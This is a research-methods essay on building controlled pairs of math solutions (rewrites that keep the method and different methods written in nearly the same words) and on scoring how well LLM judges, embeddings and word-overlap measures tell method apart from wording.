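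Replacing a formula with an equal one can change more than notation, because the new form can suggest a different method. The function in Text A, x² − x − c, equals (x − 1/2)² − 1/4 − c. This form shows that the function has a double root exactly when −1/4 − c is 0, so the solution no longer needs the discriminant. A model that makes the edit may well drop the discriminant from the next sentence. The answer key then needs a rule for whether completing the square counts as a separate method, which is debatable because the quadratic formula itself comes from completing the square.

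Lee and colleagues' example of a notation change, rewriting the line y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, carries a similar risk. The edit is harmless if the solution still uses the slope m. But the coefficients m and −1 in the new form are the components of a vector perpendicular to the line. If the rewritten solution uses that vector, its viewpoint has changed.

The check therefore uses a computer algebra program to confirm that the old and new forms are equal, and a comparison of the two texts to confirm that every later step still does what it did before. If a version has only one edit, the rest of the text should be identical.

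The algebra program may fail to show that two equal forms are equal. *ASyMOB* (2025) lists expressions that equal 1 for all values of their variables, such as sinh(log(Qx + √(Q²x² + 1)))/(Qx). SymPy could not reduce the harder trigonometric and hyperbolic ones to 1, although the language models in the study could. When the program can't determine whether two forms are equal, evaluating both at several random points will usually reveal a real difference.

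### Combining the edits

Once the single edits have passed their checks, the researcher can combine them. Lee and colleagues label the original solution L0 and rewrite it at two levels. L1 makes local changes to wording or notation, such as the new form for the line. L2 also changes the overall presentation, such as from verbose to compact. They generated three paraphrases of each original solution and found that even L1 changes could push solutions with the same method further apart than solutions with different methods.

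Comparing L1 with L2 roughly shows how much presentation adds to the distances. But L1 combines wording with notation, so their effects can't be separated. Lee and colleagues also report no check that the paraphrases kept the method. If some of them changed it, part of the measured distance correctly reflected a difference in method.

The edits should follow a fixed order, starting with reordering, while the steps are still easy to separate, then equation forms, then rephrasing and format. Renaming should come last because a program can do it, and because a model that handles the text afterwards may undo it. Hao and colleagues noticed this when they gave models the opening of a renamed solution to continue. Where the renaming had garbled the article "a", the models often restored both the article and the original variable names. This was the exception, and the typical continuation among the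 80 kept all the new names, but a rewrite that returns to the old names makes the test easier than it appears.

Each original solution yields six rewrite pairs, one for each of the five edits and one that combines them all. If a measure fails only on the combined version, the researcher can add the edits one at a time to see where the failure begins.

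## Writing different methods in nearly the same words

The two texts of a rewrite pair come from one solution, so they share a method unless the rewriting goes wrong. For a matched-wording pair, the researcher starts from two solutions with different methods and has to make their wording alike while keeping the methods apart. This takes four steps:

1. Choose a problem that allows several methods.
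2. Get a correct solution by each of two methods.
3. Rewrite one solution in the sentence pattern, symbols and length of the other.
4. Check that both texts are still correct and still differ in method.

The problem about towers of eight cubes is a convenient example, because Yang and colleagues have already listed two methods for it. A solution by the first might read:

> Text D: "Consider the cube left out. Putting it on top turns the towers into arrangements of one set of nine cubes. Counting these gives 9!/(2!·3!·4!) = 1,260, so there are 1,260 towers."

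Someone using the second method would more naturally write:

> "Split the towers by the colour of the unused cube. With red unused there are 8!/(3!·4!) = 280, with blue 8!/(2!·2!·4!) = 420, and with green 8!/(2!·3!·3!) = 560. The total is 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260."

The researcher keeps this reasoning and fits it into the sentences of Text D:

> Text E: "Consider the cube left out. Sorting by its colour splits the towers into arrangements of three sets of eight cubes. Counting these gives 8!/(3!·4!) + 8!/(2!·2!·4!) + 8!/(2!·3!·3!) = 1,260, so there are 1,260 towers."

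D still counts the arrangements of a single set of cubes, and E still counts three sets separately and adds the results. The two texts are also about equally detailed. D leaves out why no two towers give the same arrangement, and E leaves out why no tower falls under two colours.

### Finding problems with several methods

Lee and colleagues built a pipeline to find suitable problems. A small model, Qwen3-4B, first attempts each problem 16 times. The pipeline drops problems that the model solves less than 20% of the time and those whose solutions average fewer than 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-5.2 then proposes four plans for each remaining problem, without working out the answer. Qwen3-4B tries each plan eight times, and the pipeline keeps a plan if at least one attempt reaches the correct answer. Finally, GPT-5.2 counts the distinct plans among those kept, and the pipeline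 keeps the problem if there are at least three.

The share of problems that pass varies greatly between collections:

| Collection | Problems | Passed | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 1,319 | 9 | 0.7% |
| MATH training set (competition problems) | 7,500 | 2,469 | 32.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 675 | 328 | 48.6% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that methods vary more often on harder problems. This is plausible, but the filters also bias the data toward that result. The length filter probably removes many GSM8K problems before GPT-5.2 has proposed any plans, and the simplicity rule in the final prompt merges all the plans for a problem that needs only one standard equation. The yield also depends on the solver. With the stronger GPT-5.4-mini as solver, 30 problems that had failed the test passed it. A rejected problem may therefore still have several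 methods, and a researcher needs only two to build a pair.

Lee and colleagues checked the distinctness judge against human labels on 50 problems. Over five runs, about 96% of its "distinct" verdicts matched the human labels (precision 0.964), and it found about 87% of the cases that people had marked as distinct (recall 0.871). Precision matters more here because low precision puts pairs with the same method into the test, while low recall only means searching through more problems, which costs about $110 in GPT-5.2 fees for the whole MATH training set.

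Even perfect precision would not be enough, because the judge sees only the plans, and a solver can reach the right answer without following its plan. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models short strategy hints and scored only the final answers, so they had to check separately whether the solutions applied the hints. Correct solutions were much more likely than incorrect ones to apply at least one hint, but some may not have applied any. In their collection of 4,895 problems, models relied heavily on coordinates for geometry, while people preferred constructions and relations between figures. A model given a plan without coordinates may well use them anyway.

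The solver can also reach the right answer by invalid reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, gets x = −827 from it, and in the next line gives the correct x = 73. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), which examines flawed solutions to olympiad problems, most of the errors are logical fallacies and guessing. A plan is kept if one of eight attempts gets the correct answer, so a lucky guess could be enough. Someone therefore has to read each solution before it goes into a pair and label its method from the text, not the plan.

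### Keeping the tested judge out of the selection

A judge under test should not select its own matched-wording pairs or check its own rewrite pairs, because it would remove the pairs it gets wrong from the test. In Lee and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5.2 screens plans, so the effect would be weaker if GPT-5.2 were then tested on solutions. But a judge that misses the difference between two plans will probably also miss it between the solutions.

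Selection by embeddings causes a similar problem. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) looked for pairs of programs that solve the same task with different algorithms. They used an embedding model and a comparison of program structure to pick out programs that were far apart, and added five random programs per task as controls. They then ranked the pairs by the same two measures and sent the three least similar to LLM judges. Even the random controls could enter the final set only as part of one of these pairs. Two programs with different algorithms but nearly the same text would rank as too similar, so the procedure tends to exclude the pairs that a test of embeddings needs.

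Jangra and Muresan wanted varied programs, not a test of embeddings, so this exclusion did not matter for their aim. But they also trained an embedding model on the judges' labels and used it to measure the diversity of other models' programs. Training raised its agreement with a panel of six LLMs from 0.686 to 0.727, where 0.5 is chance. Three of the six had supplied the training labels, so this gain is weak evidence that the model had learned to recognise algorithms. Their check on a small set curated by people is better evidence, because its labels did not come from the judges.

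The simplest way to avoid circularity is to start from human solutions. *HARP* (2024) is a collection of competition problems, about half of which have more than one human solution, with up to 14 for a single problem. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) collected 14,223 solutions to 6,469 problems from Art of Problem Solving. Contributors to that site often build on earlier solutions, so two solutions may share a method, and people still have to label the methods. The 80 problems that Yang and colleagues labelled are ready to use, except those with only one method.

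If models have to write or check the pairs, the writer, the checker and the model being tested should all be different. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to write 270 pairs of mathematical statements and GPT-5.5 to check them, then tested embedding models. For solutions, Claude Sonnet 5 could take over the distinctness check. When Lee and colleagues tried this on plans by GPT-5.2, precision fell only from 0.980 to 0.938. Two LLMs may still miss the same errors, so human labels should determine which pairs enter the final set.

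### Rewriting one solution after the other

A language model can do the rewriting if its prompt includes the other solution as a template. *code_transformed* (2025) found that models' programs resembled a human program much more closely when the models could see it than when they saw only the task. This suggests that a template helps a model match the style. But a model that copies the template's sentences may also copy its method, so the prompt should list the steps of the solution to be rewritten and require the model to keep every one.

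The prompt used in *VoirDire* (2026), a study of LLM judges, would be a good starting point. It instructs the model to keep every fact, number, name and claim and to add nothing new. The study also sets limits on word overlap and length for each type of rewrite, and accepts a pair only if it passes checks that the content is intact. *RATE* (2024), which used rewriting to study models that score answers, found that the rewriting model often answered texts phrased as questions. A model given a mathematics problem might likewise solve it afresh, so the prompt should also forbid this.

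If a model rewrites only one text in each pair, its style might influence the judge's answer. *RATE* deals with such side effects by comparing rewrites with rewrites of rewrites. For a matched-wording pair, the researcher can get a similar benefit by having the same model rewrite both solutions to one outline. Across the set, each method should supply the outline about equally often.

The labels have to come from the rewritten texts. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that LLM rewriting seldom changed the meaning of a claim, but disagreed about which claims it had changed. A single reader's approval is therefore weak evidence that a rewrite preserved the method. Zhang and colleagues had people judge both the meaning and the fluency of their sentence pairs. The fluency check is worth copying because forcing different methods into nearly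 the same words can produce awkward text.

### Measuring how close the wording is

Lee and colleagues' scaffolding ratio measures how much text the solutions to a problem have in common. They introduced it to find problems where this shared text swamps the distances between solutions, but it also works for checking a pair. First convert each solution to lower case and split it at the spaces, so that a formula without spaces counts as one word. For n solutions, the calculation is then:

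p(w) = (number of solutions that contain the word w) / n

r(s) = average of p(w) over all the words in solution s

Scaffolding ratio = average of r(s) over the n solutions

Text D has 31 words in this sense, and 22 of them also occur in Text E. The shared words have p = 1 and the other nine have p = 1/2, so r(D) = (22 + 4.5)/31 = 0.85. Text E has 35 words, of which 22 occur in D and the other 13 have p = 1/2, so r(E) = (22 + 6.5)/35 = 0.81. The scaffolding ratio of the pair is the average of r(D) and r(E), 0.83.

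That number overstates how similar the texts are. Two solutions with no word in common would still score 0.5, because every word occurs in one solution out of two. For a pair, doubling the ratio and subtracting 1 gives the average share of words that also occur in the other text, which is 67% for D and E. Before the rewriting, D and the casework solution shared only 28%. Lee and colleagues report a median ratio of 61.2% for their problems, but it isn't comparable with these figures because they computed it over all the correct solutions to each problem, and the minimum for n solutions is 1/n.

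The ratio also ignores word order, so the two phrases about flights between New York and Florida would get a perfect score. Lee and colleagues' bigram distance accounts for order by comparing pairs of neighbouring words. It is 1 minus the fraction of the two texts' distinct word pairs that appear in both. The distance is 0.97 between D and the casework solution and 0.64 between D and E.

There is no standard threshold for how close the wording of two solutions must be, but the purpose of the test suggests one. A matched-wording pair should be closer in wording than a rewrite pair for the same problem. In the tangent problem, A and B share 66% of their words on average, while A and A′ share 34%, so a measure that followed wording would get both pairs wrong. If the two figures were about equal, such a measure might be right half the time by luck.

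### Changed mathematics is not a changed method

It would be much easier to copy a solution and change one sign. The result is a near-miss, a text that keeps the surface of the original and changes its mathematics. But a change in the mathematics usually makes the solution wrong without giving it a different method:

| Change to Text A | Correct? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| "The discriminant 1 − 4c is 0, and c = 1/4" | No | Same |
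| "The discriminant 1 + 4c is positive, and c > −1/4" | No | Same |
| Text B | Yes | Different |

The first change is an algebra mistake. The second describes lines that cut the parabola twice instead of touching it. Both versions still use the discriminant, so a judge would be correct to answer "same method, but the second text is wrong." An answer key that treated every near-miss as a different method would penalize that answer and reward a judge that reacted to any changed symbol. Near-misses are useful for testing whether a measure detects a changed claim, but that is separate from whether it compares methods.

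Researchers make this kind of edit deliberately when they want errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changes numbers and swaps operators, such as "+" for "−", to plant mistakes in a model's reasoning. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (2025) used GPT-4o to introduce errors into correct solutions. GPT-4o sometimes made superficial changes instead, so the researchers checked every solution by hand to separate these from true errors.

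Editing a problem can change which methods solve it. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) has one set of altered problems that the original reasoning still solves and another where it no longer works because an essential condition has changed. In the tangent problem, if x² is replaced with x² + 3, the discriminant method still works and gives c = 11/4, but it doesn't work if x² is replaced with eˣ. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) uses programming problems that share vocabulary but need different algorithms. However, the solutions to an original and an altered problem can't form a matched-wording pair, because they answer different questions.

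Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, separate the two cases for computer programs. One category contains programs with similar text and the same output but different steps, such as matrix multiplications with their loops in a different order. In another, a small edit changes the output too. For example, replacing "argmin" with "argmax" in a route-planning program sends the traveller to the farthest city instead of the nearest. The first category is the closest analogue to matched-wording pairs, but Zhang and Lu define it by the sequence of intermediate results, so it includes reordered loops that many programmers would call one algorithm. Reordering the independent steps of a proof likewise doesn't give a new method. Anyone borrowing these pairs would have to relabel them using their own definition of a different method.

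### Names, length and other clues

A pair can pass all these checks and still reveal the answer through a word or phrase. The most obvious clue is the name of a method, as in "by calculus". *Hermes* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether the instructions in a request call for different methods. The judge must list the technique that each instruction names after words such as "using", "via" or "by". According to the prompt, judges otherwise report different methods too often when only the wording of the instructions differs. The rule makes sense for instructions, but a judge that applied it to solutions could pass a test without following any mathematics.

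The researcher can remove a name by stating the step without it. In Text A, "the discriminant 1 + 4c is 0" becomes "1 + 4c is 0", and in Text B "the derivative 2x is 1" becomes "2x is 1". A solution by Stewart's theorem can give the equation without naming the theorem. "Double root" and "slope" should stay, because they state the idea that each solution depends on. If annotators can no longer identify the method, the edit has removed too much. It is also useful to keep the unedited pair, because a measure that separates the methods only when the names are present probably relies on them.

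Phrases that announce a change of method are easier to find. Lee and colleagues list several, including "another approach", "different approach" and "let me check another way". A program can search for these and for headings such as "Method 2", and the researcher can delete them without changing the argument.

Unequal length or detail can also let a judge or embedding tell two solutions apart without comparing their methods. One solution to the bisector problem might state the angle bisector theorem in full while the other only applies it, a difference unrelated to method. Either both texts should explain the theorem or neither should. Padding the shorter text with empty sentences would add another clue. Some differences are unavoidable. For example, Text E needs three formulas where Text D needs one.

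Such differences shouldn't predict the answer across the whole test. If matched-wording pairs usually differ in length and rewrite pairs don't, a measure could score well by counting words. The researcher can check for this by trying to predict the labels from length and the number of formulas alone. If the predictions are better than chance, some pairs need further editing or replacement.

Some pairs of methods can't be written in nearly the same words. A coordinate solution in geometry needs equations that a solution by similar triangles doesn't, and forcing both into the same sentences may make one of them unnatural or incomplete. Dropping such a pair is better than distorting it, but the researcher should report how many pairs were dropped in each subject. Otherwise, readers could mistake a test that consists mostly of algebra and counting for a test of mathematics in general.

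## Scoring a measure on both kinds of pair

Suppose a researcher has built 40 rewrite pairs and 40 matched-wording pairs and has a judge's verdict on each. Two rates describe the result:

False-split rate = rewrite pairs called different / all rewrite pairs

False-merge rate = matched-wording pairs called the same / all matched-wording pairs

The share of all 80 verdicts that match the answer key would be a simpler score, but it combines two kinds of error. A judge that splits 12 of the 40 rewrite pairs and merges no matched-wording pairs is right 68 times out of 80, or 85%, with a false-split rate of 30%. A judge that splits no rewrite pairs but merges 12 of the 40 matched-wording pairs is also right 85% of the time, with a false-merge rate of 30%. Lee and colleagues report 85% agreement for GPT-5.2 without a breakdown by type of error, so their figure would fit either judge.

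Cohen's kappa has the same weakness. When half the pairs share a method, chance agreement is 50% no matter how often the judge answers "same", so kappa is 0.70 for both judges.

A single accuracy figure is more misleading when there are more pairs of one kind than the other. The editing scheme for rewrites gives six rewrite pairs for each original solution. If each problem also has one matched-wording pair, a judge that always answers "same" is right on six pairs out of seven, or 86%. Averaging the error rates for the two kinds of pair would reveal the problem, because this judge gets 0% of the rewrite pairs wrong and 100% of the matched-wording pairs wrong, for an average of 50%.

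A judge that ignores the texts and answers "same" 90% of the time has a false-split rate of 10% and a false-merge rate of 90%. The two rates add up to 100% for any judge that ignores the texts, however often it answers "same", so a judge does better than guessing only if its rates add up to less than 100%.

### From distances to scores

An embedding or word-overlap score gives a distance for each pair but no verdict. The tangent problem shows what can go wrong, using Jaccard distance, which is simple enough to compute by hand. The Jaccard distance between two texts is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct words that appear in both. Here a word is a run of at least two letters, so formulas and single symbols don't count.

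Text A has 13 different words and Text B has 12. They share nine, which leaves 16 distinct words in total, so the distance is 7/16 = 0.44. Text A′ has 19 words and shares only three with A, for a distance of 26/29 = 0.90. These are the distances for all four kinds of pair:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same method | A and A with only its letters renamed: 0 | A and A′: 26/29 = 0.90 |
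| Different method | A and B: 7/16 = 0.44 | A′ and B: 25/28 = 0.89 |

Changing the wording adds 0.90 to the distance in the top row and about 0.45 in the bottom row, an average of 0.68. Changing the method adds 0.44 in the left column and nothing in the right, an average of 0.22. In the most important comparison, A is twice as far from A′ as from B, when it should be closer to A′. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, because three short texts chosen to show the contrast are not evidence of how word overlap behaves on real solutions.

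No threshold for turning the distances into verdicts gets both of these pairs right. A threshold between 0.44 and 0.90 produces both a false split and a false merge. A lower threshold still produces the false split, and a higher one still produces the false merge.

Concordance doesn't require a threshold. For each problem, the researcher compares every matched-wording pair with every rewrite pair and computes the share of comparisons in which the matched-wording pair has the larger distance. The score is the average of these shares over all problems. The researcher compares pairs only within a problem because solutions to some problems share much more scaffolding than solutions to others, which lowers all the distances for those problems.

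Lee and colleagues define a pairwise concordance in this way for ordinary sampled solutions. A measure that tracks wording can still score above 50% on those solutions, but it should score below 50% on controlled pairs. A score near 50% means the distances are little help in identifying which pair differs in method, and a score near 0% means they almost always indicate the wrong pair.

Their formula counts a comparison as correct only if one distance is strictly larger than the other. Under that rule, a measure that gave every pair the same distance would score 0%, as if it consistently followed wording. Counting each tie as half a success gives it 50%.

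An average can also hide differences between types of edit. These are the Jaccard distances between Text A and its rewritten versions, with A′ as the version that combines several edits:

| Version of Text A | Distance from A | Is A–B (0.44) larger? |
|---|---|---|
| Equation form | 0 | Yes |
| Reordering | 0.07 | Yes |
| Renaming | 0.13 | Yes |
| Rephrasing | 0.76 | No |
| Format and length | 0.86 | No |
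| A′ | 0.90 | No |

The renamed version is not at 0 because declaring "Write k for c" adds two words. Concordance is 3/6, or 50%, the level expected from guessing, but the measure is right about every edit that keeps most of the words and wrong about every edit that replaces them. Reporting concordance separately for each edit would show this.

Concordance can also be measured on sets of solutions. Lee and colleagues compare two equally large sets of solutions to one problem and check whether the set with more methods gets the higher diversity score. This is closer to how researchers use such scores, but each set contains many pairs, so errors are harder to trace to wording.

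### Four ways to ask for an answer

A judge can compare solutions in several formats. The table shows what a judge that follows method and one that follows wording would answer in each:

| Format | Following method | Following wording | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on each pair | A–A′ same, A–B different | A–A′ different, A–B same | Error rates add up to 100% |
| Odd one out of A, A′ and B | B | A′ | 1/3 |
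| Grouping A, A′ and B | {A, A′} and {B} | {A, B} and {A′} | 1/3 if the judge must form two groups |
| Finding a match for A among A′, B and eight unrelated solutions | A′ | B | 1/10 |

**Pairwise verdicts** give the false-split and false-merge rates directly, but those rates depend on how strict the judge is as well as on what it compares. A judge with a high false-split rate and no false merges may just answer "different" too readily. Separate verdicts on solutions A, B and C can also contradict each other, which can be detected only if the test includes all three pairs.

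**The odd-one-out format** removes the need to decide how large a difference must be. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, used it to compare teachers' and language models' written comments on mathematics lessons and student essays. Experts saw three comments on the same lesson or essay and picked the one whose content differed most. GPT-4.1 answered the same question five times for each triplet. The researchers then compared the model's distribution of answers, q, with the experts' distribution, p, by the Hellinger distance:

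H(p, q) = √(½ · Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

This score is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. On the mathematics comments, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.541 when it picked the odd one out and 0.624 when it rated the similarity of each pair. Uniform guessing, which gives each answer a probability of 1/3, averaged 0.650. The order was the same on the essay comments, with 0.374 for odd-one-out answers, 0.452 for ratings and 0.493 for uniform guessing.

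Part of the gap between the two formats may come from how Nam and colleagues converted ratings into answers. They calculated the probability that one text is the odd one out by dividing the similarity of the other two by the sum of all three similarities. With the Jaccard figures for the tangent texts, this puts 73% on A′ and 13% on B, which correctly shows that the measure follows wording. But if the three similarities were 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92, the probabilities would be 34%, 33% and 33%, even though the order is clear. Many embeddings give similarities this close together, so the conversion can make them look like uniform guessing. A test of methods should also record which text the measure ranks as the odd one out.

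The odd-one-out format can hide both kinds of error. A judge that would label A, A′ and B as three different methods still has to pick one, and may pick B. That answer is scored as correct, although the judge would have labeled A and A′ as different if given only that pair. Likewise, a judge that would label all three as the same method may pick B because of some small difference. Odd-one-out answers therefore measure the order of the differences, as concordance does, and cannot replace the two error rates.

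Many strategy judges work by **grouping a whole set** of solutions, but the number of groups is a poor score. A judge that groups A with B and leaves A′ alone finds the right number of methods, two, despite making one false split and one false merge. Lee and colleagues' coverage score, the expected number of methods among 16 correct solutions, could be right because errors like these cancel out. To find the errors, the researcher has to check whether the judge put each pair in the same group.

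Those verdicts are not independent. If a judge wrongly merges two groups of five solutions, that one decision creates 25 false merges. The grouping procedure can also affect the results. Lee and colleagues split long lists into chunks of at most eight solutions, group the solutions within each chunk, and then group one representative from each resulting group. If the first stage merges A with B, only one of them can go forward, so the second stage can't separate them. It can still merge A and A′ if the first stage split them. A test of this procedure should therefore place some pairs in the same chunk and others in different chunks.

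In **retrieval**, a measure must find a match among many candidates. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, used disguised versions of competition problems as queries and looked for each original in a collection of 117,088 problems. They report Hit@k, the share of queries for which a correct result is among the first k. The collection contained near-misses of the queries. Strict scoring counts only the original as correct, while lenient scoring also accepts the near-miss.

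For solutions, the query could be A, with A′ as the right answer and B as a distractor. Hit@10 would be perfect even if B ranked above A′ every time, and lenient scoring that accepted B would not distinguish A′ from B. Strict Hit@1 avoids both problems, but it needs complete labels. If another candidate also used the discriminant but wasn't labelled as a match, correctly ranking it first would count as an error. Rashid and Kellis therefore labelled all 336 candidates in a second test, on records of simulated household tasks.

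### Swapped order, repeated runs and unfinished answers

The order of two solutions does not affect whether they share a method, so the researcher should give the judge every pair in both orders. The researcher can then average the two verdicts and report how often they differ. In an odd-one-out test, each text should appear equally often in each position.

Some distance measures also depend on which solution comes first. RPD, which Lee and colleagues tested, matches each step of the first solution with the most similar step of the second and averages the distances. If the second solution contains every step of the first and several more, the distance is small from the first to the second but larger from the second to the first. Averaging the two distances removes the dependence on order.

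Language models can also give different verdicts on the same pair from one run to the next, so the researcher should run each pair several times and average the results before calculating anything else. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why repeated answers to one question can't count as separate observations. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. Once each pair has a few runs, adding problems will usually help more than adding runs.

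Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, can change the average score as well as the variation. Miller therefore advises against it unless the researcher wants to study low temperature itself. The test should use the settings that the judge will have in practice.

A less obvious problem is that a response cut off at the model's output limit may still contain something that looks like a verdict. Rashid and Kellis found that 63.3% of one judge's 2,000 step-by-step responses had stopped in the middle of the reasoning, although their program had extracted an answer from them. They excluded all 2,000. When comparing solutions, a judge might write "these look like the same method, but" and then reach the limit. A program searching for the word "same" would then record the opposite of what the judge was about to conclude.

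To catch unfinished answers, the researcher can require a marked final answer and check the code that model providers return to show why a response ended. The researcher should report the share of unfinished answers separately for each kind of pair. In an abandoned pilot, Rashid and Kellis found that a model solving problems ran out of space in 50% to 53% of attempts with extra context and 38.6% without it, which made the comparison invalid. Wordy rewrites could create the same imbalance between rewrite pairs and matched-wording pairs.

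### Chance levels and intervals

The chance level varies when the number of right answers does. If a problem has N candidate solutions and g of them share the query's method, a random ranking puts one of them first with probability g/N. The probability that at least one is among the first k is

1 − C(N − g, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten candidates, chance for the first place is 10% if one shares the method and 40% if four do. Rashid and Kellis calculated this for every household-task query and averaged the results. Their baseline was 15.3%, so a measure that put a right answer first 15% of the time had found nothing, although 15% of 336 candidates might sound like a hard target. For groupings, the researcher can keep the group sizes and shuffle the solutions among them many times to see how many pairs come out right by luck.

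Intervals need more care, because pairs from one problem tend to succeed or fail together. A judge that splits A from its rephrased version will probably split A from A′ too. The design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, estimates how much this matters:

Design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of pairs per problem, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same problem. Lee and colleagues had people label 80 pairs, four from each problem. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5 and the 80 pairs would carry as much information as 32 independent ones, but the true correlation may be higher or lower. In tests with several questions about each text, Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error up to three times as large.

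The usual remedy is to resample problems instead of pairs. A program draws problems at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test. It keeps all the pairs from each problem it draws and recalculates both error rates. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval for each rate. The same procedure works for concordance and matters there because one problem can supply hundreds of comparisons. Lee and colleagues drew 500 comparisons of sets per problem, but only 58 problems had enough solutions for one of their strictest tests, so that test is small despite its 29,000 comparisons.

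Resampling gives no useful interval when a measure makes no errors, because every resample also has no errors and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Rashid and Kellis report the opposite case, a Hit@1 of 0%, and call its zero-width interval degenerate. An exact calculation avoids this problem. If the measure's true rate of false splits is p, the probability of no errors in 60 independent pairs is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when p is 4.9%. A perfect score on 60 pairs is therefore still compatible with about one false split in 20. The two-sided 95% interval runs from 0% to 6.0%.

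"Independent" here means one pair per problem. If the 60 pairs came from ten problems, and all six pairs from each problem succeeded or failed together, there would be only ten independent results and the one-sided limit would be 26%.

The standard formulas are unreliable on small tests even when there are some errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores. The usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. For independent questions, they recommend the Wilson interval, which standard software provides, or a Bayesian one. They also found that formulas that allow for groups give overly narrow intervals on small tests. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for such formulas, so a test of methods should preferably have at least 50 problems,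 however many pairs it gets from each.

When two measures run on the same pairs, the researcher should calculate the difference for each problem and put an interval around the average difference. This removes much of the variation caused by some problems being harder than others. Testing ten measures on six kinds of rewrite gives 60 results, of which about three would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes corrections for this and estimates how many items a test needs. Under the standard formula for two independent samples, a test needs about 200 independent pairs per measure to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-split rate of 10% from one of 20%. Using the same pairs for both measures usually reduces that number.

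### Checking the test with word overlap

A test can be large and carefully scored and still fail to separate wording from method. One way to find out is to run a lexical control, a deliberately naive word-overlap score, on the same test. Rashid and Kellis average three numbers between 0 and 1:

- the share of distinct words that the two texts have in common
- a similarity based on how many single-character edits turn one text into the other
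- the ratio of the texts' lengths

Any success this score has must come from the wording.

In their retrieval test, Rashid and Kellis let the control re-sort the ten candidates that an embedding had ranked highest. They then calculated how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

Share of gap closed = (Hit@1 after − Hit@1 before) / (Hit@10 − Hit@1 before)

If the result is positive, texts with the right structure also tend to share more words with the query, so a good score could come from matching either the wording or the method. If the result is negative, word overlap favors the wrong answers, and a measure can't do well by relying on it. The control helped on the household tasks and hurt on the lightly disguised mathematics problems. The mathematics test was built by removing shared wording from the right answers and keeping it in the near-misses, while the wording of the household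 tasks varied only incidentally.

A result of zero could mean that word overlap is uninformative, or that Hit@1 was already 0% and the control could not lower it. Rashid and Kellis therefore also checked whether each wrong answer that ranked first shared more wording with the query than the right answer did.

For a test made of pairs, the researcher can calculate the control's concordance. A value above 50% means the matched-wording pairs differ too much in wording, or the rewrites change the wording too little. A test whose rewrites only rename symbols would have this problem with any score that ignores formulas, as the Jaccard distances for Text A show.

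A concordance near 0% rules out success through word overlap. But if the pair with less similar wording always shares the method, a measure can still get every comparison right by choosing that pair. A judge with no exposure to the test is unlikely to do this, but a model trained on such pairs could learn to. Adding near-copies of solutions and ordinary pairs that differ in both method and wording removes this shortcut. With all four kinds of tangent pair, the Jaccard distance is right on two of the four comparisons between a different-method pair and a same-method pair, so neither word overlap nor its reverse does better than chance.

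## How embeddings and word-overlap measures fail on solutions

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct tests of distance measures on solutions. In one test, they rewrote solutions while keeping the method. In another, they checked whether the measures do worse on problems whose solutions share much of their text. Both tests used bigram distance and the cosine distance between embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

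### Rewrites that outweigh a change of method

Lee and colleagues found that both measures tracked wording on the rewrites. After the L1 rewrites, which only change wording or notation locally, pairs with the same method were farther apart than the original pairs with different methods. The L2 rewrites, which also change the presentation, added little to that distance.

Small edits have a large effect on bigram distance because replacing one word changes two word pairs, one with the word before it and one with the word after. If a rewrite replaces every fourth word, half of the word pairs change and the distance is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67. That is more than the 0.64 between Texts D and E, which count the towers of cubes by different methods. Changes of notation also have this effect. Rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 keeps only one of the four original word pairs, "+ b".

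Embeddings, which don't count words, may fail because all the solutions to a problem concern the same subject, which leaves little distance to reflect other differences. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) calculated the cosine distance for 8,986 pairs of solutions to 100 problems. Most distances fell between 0 and 0.04, on a scale that runs to 2. When distances are this close together, a small shift caused by wording can change which of two pairs is farther apart.

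Lee and colleagues conclude from the small gap between L1 and L2 that local rewording causes most of the distortion. For bigram distance, the gap might also be small because the distance can't exceed 1, so once the L1 edits have broken most of the word pairs, the L2 edits can't raise it much further. Cosine distances between solutions are far below their maximum, so the embedding result is better evidence for the conclusion.

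The comparison used whole distributions of distances, so it shows that rewording can affect distance more than a change of method does, but not how often this happens among solutions to the same problem. Calculating concordance separately for L1 and L2 would measure how often.

### Problems whose solutions share most of their text

To test the effect of shared wording, Lee and colleagues calculated the scaffolding ratio of each of the 20 problems in their human-labelled set. They split the problems at the median ratio of 61.2% and checked how well each measure separated same-method pairs from different-method pairs in each half. Both measures did substantially worse on the problems with more shared text.

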